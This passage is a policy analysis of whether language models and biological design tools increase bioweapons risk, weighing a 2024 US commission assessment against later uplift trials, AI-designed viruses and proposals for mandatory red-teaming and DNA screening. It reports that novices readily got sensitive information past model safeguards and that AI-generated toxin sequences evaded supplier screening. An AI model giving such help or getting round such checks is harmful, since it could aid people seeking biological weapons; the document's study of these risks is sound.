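The models' safeguards further complicate the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B was more willing to answer, but checking its answers slowed its users down. RAND did not test models without guardrails, although it noted that such models might be less capable. Staff attributed the absence of uplift to the lack of new information, but refusals were probably part of the reason, at least for LLM A. If so, the study supports keeping safeguards but provides little evidence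 about what would happen if developers removed them.

RAND also tested planning, not laboratory work. Matthew Walsh (2024), who had reviewed Batalis's explainer before it came out, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that for this reason RAND's conclusion that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack "may be an overstatement." The point matters even more for the commission, because its second reason is about laboratory skill, which the experiment did not examine. Troubleshooting an experiment is a different task from planning an attack, and a model could be better at it, though it is also plausible that a chatbot too weak to help with a plan would hardly help with the harder work that follows.

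RAND acknowledged most of these limits. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the researchers could not say how far attack planning exceeded the models' abilities. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

The commission's staff acknowledged in their first paper that there was "very little quantitative study" of the subject, and in their third that few empirical studies had measured the actual risk from specific LLMs or BDTs. This evidence supported saying that nobody had yet shown a significant increase in risk, but staff made the stronger claim that there was no significant increase. At the end of the year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still found the existing studies nascent and often speculative. In 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which contradicted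 the staff's conclusion.

The evidence on BDTs was weaker still, since RAND did not test them. According to NSCEB, researchers had used BDTs to generate potentially risky genetic sequences, but nobody had shown that the sequences could produce a harmful agent in the laboratory. Experiments had therefore neither supported nor ruled out the most serious risks in the table. Staff suggested that policymakers or industry develop safe, systematic ways to test for such risks, and took up the idea in the fourth paper.

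The later paper *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* cites reports by both RAND and the commission as having "claimed no effect". The commission ran no experiment of its own and relied on RAND's, so the two citations amount to one result and make the evidence look broader than it was.

### Help that is not new information

The staff's first reason is mistaken because an LLM can add to the danger without telling people anything new. It can help them use public information, just as accountants help people apply US tax law, all of which is public.

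In the same paper, staff also wrote that LLMs could help experts and amateurs quickly collect and synthesize biological information, which could also inform someone who wanted to create something harmful. Batalis thought chatbots might increase the likelihood, ease or speed of finding the necessary information, because users would not need to know the scientific terms. Sandbrink added that an LLM, unlike a search engine, can point out problems the user did not know to ask about. One RAND cell complained that its model "just saves time", but time matters to someone working in secret. The experiment gave every cell the same limits and scored only the quality of the plans, so cells got no credit for finishing faster.

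The staff's second reason, that a chatbot cannot teach laboratory skill, is better but too simple. Sandbrink divides the knowledge that scientists seldom write down into several kinds. Some of it is physical, such as the feel of handling a pipette, and the staff were probably right that a chatbot cannot teach this. Some consists of small adjustments to a procedure that scientists could describe but rarely do, and some comes from combining several fields of expertise. An AI assistant might help with these last two kinds.

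Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, failed at a crucial laboratory task despite having the written protocols. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant might have helped with troubleshooting, but nobody can know whether it would have, and the cult's program had other problems. The case also supports the view of the commission's staff, since a trained scientist with written instructions still failed.

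The only risk that staff listed for amateurs with LLMs was misplaced confidence, which may be more serious than it looks. A novice who wrongly believes that a chatbot has supplied everything necessary will probably fail. But Batalis and Sandbrink pointed out that this belief could draw in people who had assumed bioweapons were beyond them, and more attempts mean a greater chance that one succeeds. This could happen even if the chatbot's answers were no better than a search engine's.

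### Chatbots that operate design tools

Staff also considered the two kinds of tool in combination. They wrote that a future chatbot could help both amateurs and experts program a more sophisticated BDT that generates risky protocols. They called this "still far from a reality", but mentioned that LOWE, a chatbot for drug discovery from Recursion, already operated BDTs.

The two statements are compatible, because drug discovery software that works for trained employees is very different from a tool that could guide an amateur to a dangerous pathogen. But staff were also reassured that only people at the company could use the software. Restricting access was a business decision, which Recursion could reverse and competitors need not copy. Batalis described the state of the technology more carefully. She wrote that chatbots that turn plain-language requests into instructions for specialized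 tools had "shown initial success for some tasks" but were not mature enough to guide a beginner through the whole process.

The timing matters because the staff's only reason for seeing no risk from amateurs with BDTs was that amateurs could not use them. Sandbrink noted that universities and companies often released the tools as open source, so many were already available to anyone. Amateurs were held back by a lack of skill, and RAND warned in a later report that LLM agents may weaken that barrier.

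## Whether later evidence supports that assessment

Researchers have since run many of the experiments that the commission's staff lacked in January 2024. The results bear on four of the staff's claims: that LLMs offer no information beyond what is already on the internet, that they cannot replace laboratory training, that amateurs cannot use BDTs, and that nobody had shown AI-designed sequences could produce a harmful agent. The claim about information is now wrong. The claim about laboratory training held up in the largest trial so far, although it used models from mid-2025. The evidence on BDTs has developed quickly but does not yet extend to amateurs or to human diseases.

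### What models add to an internet search

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues. The result suggests that LLMs do more than repeat what a search engine can find, since otherwise experts with internet access should have done at least as well as o3.

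A test like this doesn't measure how well a person can use the model. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, many of them from the AI company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio, therefore gave LLMs to novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between LLMs and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who could program and had studied science or engineering, typically worked on one longer coding problem each, with or without LLMs.

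Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had taken four of the tests, and novices with LLMs outscored them on three. The LLMs often scored higher alone than novices using them did, so the novices were not using some of the models' good advice. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

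The main weakness is the small sample, since ten people produced the results on six of the eight tests. Everyone knew whether they had an LLM, and a few participants found some of the questions online. An effect this large would probably also appear in a larger study, but the study tested only work done on a computer.

A complete attack plan is harder to produce than a set of answers, and the evidence on planning is closer to the staff's view. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific education, or none in the nuclear case, planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had a search engine, another had an AI model from the start, and a third planned with the search engine and revised the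 plan with the model in a later session. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

For biology, the Amazon result agrees with the RAND study of January 2024, which also found no significant improvement. But it comes from one company's evaluation before release, so it may not apply to stronger models. A similar trial limited to biology, using the best current models with their safeguards off, would show whether better information now leads to better plans.

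Developers have also begun to ask whether releasing a new model adds to the danger from models that people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this question, in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Each participant relied entirely on either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. Because the trial was designed to measure added danger, it had no group using only the internet. The results were not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. The question is reasonable, but if every company compares its new model with the last one released, the total risk could grow a great deal without any single release appearing to matter.

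The staff had also treated new insights from LLMs as a concern for the future. Since then, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio have used GPT-5 to improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. The model introduced a mechanism that OpenAI calls novel, and the procedure became 79 times as efficient. The experiments covered one harmless procedure in a deliberately simple system, so they are poor evidence about weapons. But if the mechanism is new, nobody could have found it with a search engine.

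### A trial with 153 novices

The staff's other reason for reassurance was that laboratory work takes hands-on training. Earlier studies of that point were mostly very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site let 153 people with almost no laboratory experience use a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without a teacher. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus.

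The LLM group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers, so refusals are less likely to explain poor results than they were in the RAND study.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
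| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result, in the top row, supports the staff's assessment. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which makes sense if they needed to watch somebody do the work. LLM users thought the models were less help by the eighth week than in the second, while people without LLMs became more convinced that one would have helped them.

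Only nine people completed the core tasks, though, which is too few to show much about the difference between the two groups. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

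Several other measures favor the LLMs. LLM users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it suggests a modest benefit, whereas the staff had seen none.

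### Why most of the novices failed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the LLM group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed it, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people began the laboratory work with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21 percent to as much as 41 percent.

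Choosing the materials required no manual skill, and the LLMs often gave bad advice about it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That weakens the trial as evidence that the barrier is purely physical, but it doesn't prove that novices with newer models would succeed, because people who started with a wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory even with a correct one.

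Some SecureBio staff, including Mak, argue that the physical barrier is already low. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, points out that "tacit knowledge", the know-how people acquire through practice, covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills. They cite the 7,500 students who compete each year to engineer biological systems, though these students can usually ask somebody for help.

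The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a teacher, which was much better than the researchers had expected. But it also counts against the argument, because about 94 percent of the participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the separate steps into one project.

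Raj Panjabi thinks these obstacles still matter. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) writes that an attacker needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". Panjabi would change this view if there were evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgment, or that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.

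A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models could supply such evidence, if enough people took part. By a rough calculation, the trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate. A larger effect would be easier to detect and more alarming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the internet group's success rate stayed the same, a fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of the LLM group finished the core tasks.

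### What AI companies decided

AI companies have acted as though the risk is serious. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models would help novices acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues write that the models gave notable help, or "uplift", and that this contributed to a stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also caution that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people.

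The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) lists later steps by AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing several kinds of risk, including biological ones. OpenAI has also offered up to $50,000 for a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, to learn where they fail. In June, Anthropic proposed that developers be required to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. In October, leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for stronger internal controls on biosecurity and other risks. Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves the companies to decide what the safeguards should be.

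These decisions are only indirect evidence about the size of the risk. A company may add safeguards as a precaution or to reassure regulators, and by warning about a model's dangers it also advertises the model's abilities. But developers see test results that outsiders do not, and safeguards can hinder paying customers who do legitimate biology.

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of actual misuse is more informative. Panjabi counts five cases, including one involving a researcher studying how a strain of bird flu adapts to mammals, and says the company banned the accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic called the users "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm. The cases therefore do not show that anyone was trying to build a weapon.

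They do expose a gap in the 2024 table, where staff saw no risk of concern from experts with LLMs. Trained scientists already have the manual skills that most of the novices lacked, so good advice could help them more. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Hong and colleagues contrast their result with studies in which AI helped trained researchers work faster. A randomized laboratory trial with experienced biologists doing a harmless task would test the expert half of the table directly.

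### Amateurs and design tools

Staff thought amateurs lacked the biology and computing skills to use BDTs. Computing is probably now the smaller obstacle of the two, since an LLM can write code and explain it. The 47 people in Zhang and colleagues' coding group had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and access to LLMs improved results on nearly all of the study's tasks. But the group could already program in Python, so they were not the complete amateurs that staff had in mind.

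AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, could remove more of the difficulty. The staff's only similar example in 2024 was Recursion's in-house chatbot. Hong and colleagues mention that Biomni Lab, a newer system specialized in biology, makes far fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing laboratory procedures than the general models in their trial.

Agents can now run laboratory equipment as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments with DNA. The user needs less expertise than before, but the system still depends on the expertise of other people, who built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did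 not involve living cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined BDTs in their 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It concluded that anyone who wanted to misuse the tools still needed some expertise, though future agents might reduce how much. In August 2026, the biosecurity lawyer Doni Bloomfield also spoke of agents that coach nonexperts through biological design as a future possibility, in Pappas's *Scientific American* article *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

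The staff's claim that amateurs could not use BDTs now looks less secure, but none of these studies refutes it. Researchers could test the claim directly and fairly safely by asking people with no training in biology or programming to design a harmless protein. Half would get an agent connected to a BDT, half would get the BDT alone, and an independent laboratory would make the proteins. If the people with agents regularly designed proteins that worked, the empty "amateur with a BDT" cell in the 2024 table would need filling in.

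### Viruses designed with AI

The staff's remaining claim was that nobody had shown an AI-designed sequence could produce a harmful agent. A year later, the National Academies' committee reached a similar but more detailed conclusion. It found that AI tools could design simple molecules, possibly including altered versions of known toxins that get past the screening of DNA orders, but that designing a virus from the bottom up was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools".

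The committee gave several reasons. A virus has to copy itself, infect a host and spread, and each of these abilities depends on many interacting parts. Researchers had too little good data connecting viral sequences to these abilities. Even a promising design would need extensive laboratory testing, and better BDTs would not remove the difficulty of physically producing a weapon.

The staff's concern about toxins soon proved justified. They warned in 2024 that experts might use biological design tools to evade screening. Pappas reports that Microsoft discovered in 2025 that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past suppliers' screening, which led to hurried software patches.

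Later evidence supports the distinction between molecules and viruses less well. In September 2025, researchers posted a paper on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, whose complete genomes they had designed with an AI model. *Science* published the work in August 2026. *Ученые впервые создали работающие вирусы с помощью ИИ* (Венжега, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested were viable. At that rate, about one in 18, laboratory testing was still essential, but the researchers did not have to test thousands of designs.

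These viruses are dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. They are more than 90 percent similar to some existing viruses, and the researchers used a model whose training data contained no viruses of plants or animals. Pappas notes that these precautions were largely voluntary. The model is open-source, and other researchers have already adapted it for different tasks.

Some observers doubt that the viruses should be called new. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the model to an LLM that has studied many copies of a famous poem, is given its first line and writes a slightly altered version. On this view, the model can produce variations on one family of viruses but cannot yet invent others. This is a good objection, and it affects how much of the National Academies' assessment still holds. The statement that AI could not design a self-replicating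 virus was out of date within the year if a close relative of a known virus counts as a new design, but still holds if it does not. Either way, the result does not contradict the committee's formal conclusion, which concerned agents that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic.

The staff's sentence remains technically true, since a virus that kills only bacteria is not a harmful agent in the sense they meant. But the sentence was somewhat reassuring because designs made on a computer might not work in a laboratory, and designs for one simple kind of virus now do work there.

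The National Academies' committee named four developments to monitor: accurate prediction of how a pathogen spreads and causes disease, AI design of complete replicating agents, designs that need almost no laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. AI has now designed replicating agents, though only bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and AutoDNA is a more capable automated laboratory. One in 18 designs succeeded, so designs still need a good deal of testing. The bacteriophage work provides no evidence about predicting the spread of human disease.

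Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers "don't have a great sense" of how the ability to design viruses is progressing, or whether full capability would follow within months of early signs. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defense before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

Making a harmful virus from an AI design would settle the staff's claim, but nobody should run that experiment. Bloomfield wants great caution and safeguards before anyone extends the work to viruses that infect more complex life. Harmless bacteriophages could provide indirect evidence. If AI models began to produce working phages that differed greatly from any known virus, and most of the designs worked at the first attempt, the remaining technical obstacles to designing a pathogen would look much smaller.

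### Whether the 2024 finding has expired

One can defend the staff's finding as correct when they wrote it but now outdated, since they limited it to the LLMs of that time. Even the much better models of mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete the laboratory tasks, so the models of 2023 probably would not have helped either. The staff's wording was too confident for the evidence they had, but their conclusion about the overall risk was probably correct.

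The assessment soon became outdated. About a year later, an LLM outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting, one of the tasks for which staff had expected LLMs to be useful but not dangerous. As of December 2026, the models covered by the assessment are about three years old.

Others would say that the physical steps still limit most people, whatever an LLM can tell them. The laboratory trial, the human help that AutoDNA needed and Panjabi's assessment all support this. So does the Congressional Research Service's caution that AI-generated designs may not be viable. This view and the view that the finding has expired can both be right, because information and laboratory skill are separate barriers and only the first has clearly fallen.

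However, the physical limits are less reassuring than they may seem. "Most people" does not include trained biologists, who are the most likely to succeed. The best evidence for the limits also comes from models more than a year old, and Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the models caused part of the novices' failure. The physical limits probably still hinder amateurs, but how much they hinder amateurs who use current models is unknown.

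### What changed in the final report

The commission could have revised the 2024 judgment in its final report of April 2025, but the commissioners had completed that report in 2024, before o3's results in virology, the Active Site trial and the AI-designed viruses.

On design tools, the final report stays close to the staff's position. The commissioners accept that AI could help someone design a pathogen, but they use the point mainly as a defensive reason to lead the field. Their larger claim, that biology is becoming "a field of design", fits the bacteriophage result well, but it also makes the 2024 table harder to rely on. Staff were reassured because BDTs were difficult to use. The commissioners hope for a "ChatGPT moment" in biotechnology, and that reassurance would no longer hold if the tools became as easy to use as ChatGPT.

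The commission has not updated its final report to reflect the newer evidence. The copy it posted in July 2026, five months after Hong and colleagues published the trial, is almost the same length as the September 2025 copy. The commission is about to close, so a revised assessment of the risk will probably have to come from someone else.

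## The dispute over mandatory safeguards

Nobody has settled how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons, so the government has to decide what to require of companies before the evidence is complete. In January 2024 the commission's staff suggested guidance, quick reviews and regular intelligence reports. About ten weeks later, four organizations that work on biosecurity replied that Congress should make some safeguards mandatory. Their position has since gained much of the support they sought on synthetic DNA, but very little on AI models.

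### The staff's options

The fourth AI paper, reprinted in the National Academies packet, describes two options for overseeing AI models. One is publication standards. Agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health would bring AI developers and scientific journals together to write guidance on publishing the code of models that someone could use for harm. They could also advise on guardrails for public models used in biology. Researchers and editors would have a common standard but would not have to follow it.

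The other option is an independent group to assess the risks of models. Congress would authorize the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, to set up and oversee the group in consultation with the intelligence agencies. Its members would be university and industry experts in both biology and computer science. They would adapt each assessment to the type of model and the biological risk.

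Staff wanted these assessments to be quick because a slow process "might stifle innovation", and flexible because AI models and their risks keep changing. This concern is reasonable, since a year-long review might end after the developer had replaced the model. But staff did not say whether developers would have to submit their models or what would happen to a model that did badly, and those details would largely decide how much the group mattered.

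For the longer term, staff suggested that the intelligence agencies work with academic and industry experts to assess emerging threats and countermeasures every year. The assessments would be unclassified, possibly with a classified annex, and the agencies would need to hire more people trained in both AI and biotechnology. The government would decide on rules after gathering this evidence, which staff expected to justify different kinds of oversight.

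The paper also proposes an AIxBio consortium, which NIST could run. Members from government, industry and universities would share best practices, identify who funds research in the field and improve access to data. Staff modeled it on consortia that Congress had created for quantum technology and for 3D printing in defense. Those consortia exist mainly to develop an industry, which helps explain why staff listed this one under innovation.

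### What the biosecurity organizations wanted

The reply came on April 9, 2024, from the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biology program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised much of the commission's work. It strongly agreed with the proposals for a consortium and an independent assessment group, and predicted that AI would bring "extraordinary benefits" in medicine. Its main complaint was that the safeguards would come too late and too few would be compulsory.

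The commission's interim report had mentioned wastewater testing and DNA screening. Hopkins and colleagues supported both but also wanted the government to act at an earlier stage, on the AI models that might produce a dangerous design.

They asked the commission to prioritize two classes of risk. The first is AI that makes it faster or simpler to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories. The second is AI that helps create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. They encouraged AI companies to concentrate their red-teaming on these threats, beyond the usual focus on agents that do not spread from person to person. They deliberately kept the scope narrow so that "the vast majority" of AI work in biotechnology could go ahead unobstructed.

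Before releasing a model with significant dual-use risks, its developer would have to evaluate and red-team it, at a minimum for pandemic risks. If testers found a danger, the developer might remove some of the training data, try to make the model "unlearn" it, or keep the dangerous information from becoming public. A federal agency would audit the models and tell Congress what further powers it needed to deal with problems.

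That last step makes the request more modest than "mandatory" suggests. Hopkins and colleagues said it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit a developer's red-teaming or to act on a model it found dangerous. They wanted Congress to require the tests immediately and decide the remedies afterward. They also wanted the government to define unacceptable risk but did not propose a threshold.

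The four organizations were more specific about synthetic DNA. They wanted to require every supplier, and every manufacturer of the machines that make DNA, to screen all orders and customers, and to require every buyer to use a supplier that did so. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already called for a purchasing rule for federally funded research, which the organizations wanted to extend to everyone else.

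### Replies to the staff's proposals

Hopkins and colleagues criticized the publication standards most. They agreed that guidance would be useful but called a heavy emphasis on publication "a failed strategy", citing experience with risky pathogen research. By the time a scientist submits a paper, collaborators have already shared the dangerous information, often without any security. Journals don't want to decide what is too dangerous to print and have often asked the government to decide earlier. Hopkins and colleagues therefore wanted officials to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funded or started the work.

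A funder can judge an experiment on a virus from the plan, which names the virus and the intended change, but it is often unclear what an AI model can do until someone has trained and tested it. A review before funding would therefore probably catch projects with an openly dangerous purpose but miss general tools that turned out to be dangerous. Tests before release would catch more of those tools.

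Release also makes a model impossible to recall. Hopkins and colleagues asked funders and developers to reconsider the academic practice of openly sharing the few biological design tools that could add to the most serious risks. Other researchers have already adapted the open-source model behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, which shows how little control the original developers keep.

Hopkins and colleagues proposed that the independent assessment group evaluate tools in tiers. Most tools would get a rapid assessment, but those that reduced the time, money or skill needed to build a pandemic pathogen would get a more rigorous one. This addresses most of the staff's concern about delay, if the group has enough people to sort the tools quickly. That may be difficult, since the organizations also reported a shortage of people able to red-team AI models for biological threats.

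They thought the consortium should share information on biological risks and ways to reduce them. At a November 2023 meeting held by the Johns Hopkins center, AI companies, officials and biosecurity experts had seen a need for somewhere to exchange red-teaming results. They said the yearly intelligence assessments were useful but did not reduce risk by themselves. They also asked for security conditions on the proposed data collections and cloud labs.

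### Competition as a guide to oversight

Staff had also wanted to compare American biotechnology with that of the country's adversaries, so that oversight would avoid "ceding any competitive advantage". Hopkins and colleagues agreed that the government should know where its rivals stood, but wrote that oversight "should not be primarily calibrated" by such comparisons. They argued that its main purpose should be to protect the public from the worst risks, above all pandemics, and that a successful policy also leaves room for a robust biotechnology industry.

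They have the stronger argument. A sensible rule depends on both what it would cost American companies and how many people an engineered pathogen might kill, and a comparison with China can help show only the first. Taken literally, the staff's wording would exclude any safeguard that put an American company at the slightest disadvantage. Staff probably did not mean it so strictly, because the same paper suggests a group to assess risky models.

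But competition does matter to safety. The US cannot easily regulate a model that a Chinese company trains and lets anyone download. If American rules pushed users toward such models, US companies would lose business and the public would gain little protection. Tests limited to pandemic risks are less likely to drive users away than broad restrictions, since most customers never need the abilities those tests cover.

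The two groups also differed over which countries to work with. Staff suggested an AIxBio working group within a body such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hopkins and colleagues wanted a wider international forum as well, because research with biosecurity implications takes place in many other countries. A forum without China would have little influence on China, which is the commission's main concern.

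### The answer in the final report

The commissioners responded in section 4.4 of the April 2025 final report. The section's only recommendation is that Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. NSCEB suggests a new entity in the Department of Commerce, although it calls this only "one solution".

The commissioners start from the view that the existing tools are "blunt and reactive". One tool is the moratorium, which scientists used in the early days of genetic engineering and which many technology leaders demanded for large AI experiments after ChatGPT appeared. Innovators lose time, money and public trust when their work is stopped unexpectedly. Another tool is the list of dangerous organisms, which works poorly for risks that nobody understands yet. The commissioners also complain that the government seldom checks whether its tools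 work, so it doesn't know how much safety they provide or how much innovation they prevent.

One of their examples supports the other side. They write that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on synthesis screening. That guidance was voluntary, so the difficulty of changing binding rules cannot explain the delay. The delay suggests that officials can neglect guidance just as easily as regulation.

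The new entity would identify emerging risks, fund research on safety tools, promote best practices, consolidate and oversee existing policies, and work with other countries. It would have legal authority to enforce synthesis screening procedures, oversee the federal program that controls access to the most dangerous pathogens, and license all high-containment laboratories. The licensing system goes beyond what the four organizations had requested, so the commissioners were clearly willing to regulate laboratories.

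The commissioners said much less about AI models. The entity might fund the use of machine learning to judge how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is, and it would help other agencies with cybersecurity policies that involve biological algorithms. It would also test "equipment and advanced tools" in the laboratory. That phrase could include AI models, but the commissioners did not mention models there, and no developer would have to submit one. This is a large gap, because the report expects AI to transform biology.

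| Request of April 2024 | Answer in section 4.4 | Who would act, and would it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory evaluation and red-teaming of highly capable AI models | No such requirement | Nobody; no duty on AI developers |
| Priority for two classes of pandemic risk | A general duty to identify emerging risks, without this priority | The new entity; no duty on developers |
| Compulsory synthesis screening for all suppliers and buyers | Enforcement of screening procedures, without saying whether they would cover privately funded buyers | The new entity; binding if Congress gave it the power |
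| Protection of the public as the main aim of oversight | Policies that reduce risk but do not "stifle innovation" | Congress and the executive branch; a principle only |

None of this binds anyone until Congress legislates. The commissioners came closest to agreeing with the four organizations on synthesis screening. They noted that the screening frameworks applied only to federal research, and that the industry itself wanted an enforceable standard.

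The Federation of American Scientists had signed the reply of April 2024, but it endorsed the final report two days after publication. Its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) supports the recommendations, mostly for their likely effect on growth, coordination and the workforce. A Federation manager said that advocates should keep "refining, and adding additional recommendations", and another staff member mentioned reducing the risks of misuse. The endorsement neither withdraws nor repeats the earlier request for mandatory tests.

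In the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026), Sam Weiss Evans went further in support of the commission's plan for a single biosecurity body. Evans argues that responsibilities are scattered because the government waits for something to go wrong and then gives the job to whichever agency is most convenient. Evans estimates that with one responsible body, DNA screening would have taken 18 months to introduce instead of two decades. The estimate is hard to test, and a single body could also be slow or grow too close to the industry it oversees. Still, the Federation's position shows that one can support both mandatory safeguards and the institution the commission proposed.

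### From voluntary screening to a funding condition

DNA screening is the best available test of whether guidance is enough, because the government tried guidance first. After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private companies began to develop software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In 2009 DNA manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily.

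On April 29, 2024, less than three weeks after the four organizations replied to the commission, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under Biden's AI order. The framework encouraged suppliers to screen. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, recipients of federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from suppliers that followed it. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

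In July 2025, *Recommendations to OTSP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, from the advocacy group ARI, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations". A company has less reason to invest in screening if the next president may drop the requirement. ARI wanted Congress to write the requirement into law and create a process for agencies to update the details without new legislation. Such a process is a good answer to the fear that binding rules must be rigid.

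A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology in December 2025. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes John Joyce, the physician who chaired it, as saying that the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate. Jassi Pannu, who had co-written the reply to the commission, told the subcommittee that Congress could make synthesis screening mandatory nationwide. Pannu was answering a question about the synthesis provisions of Trump's order, so the answer does not show that Pannu had lost interest in testing AI models.

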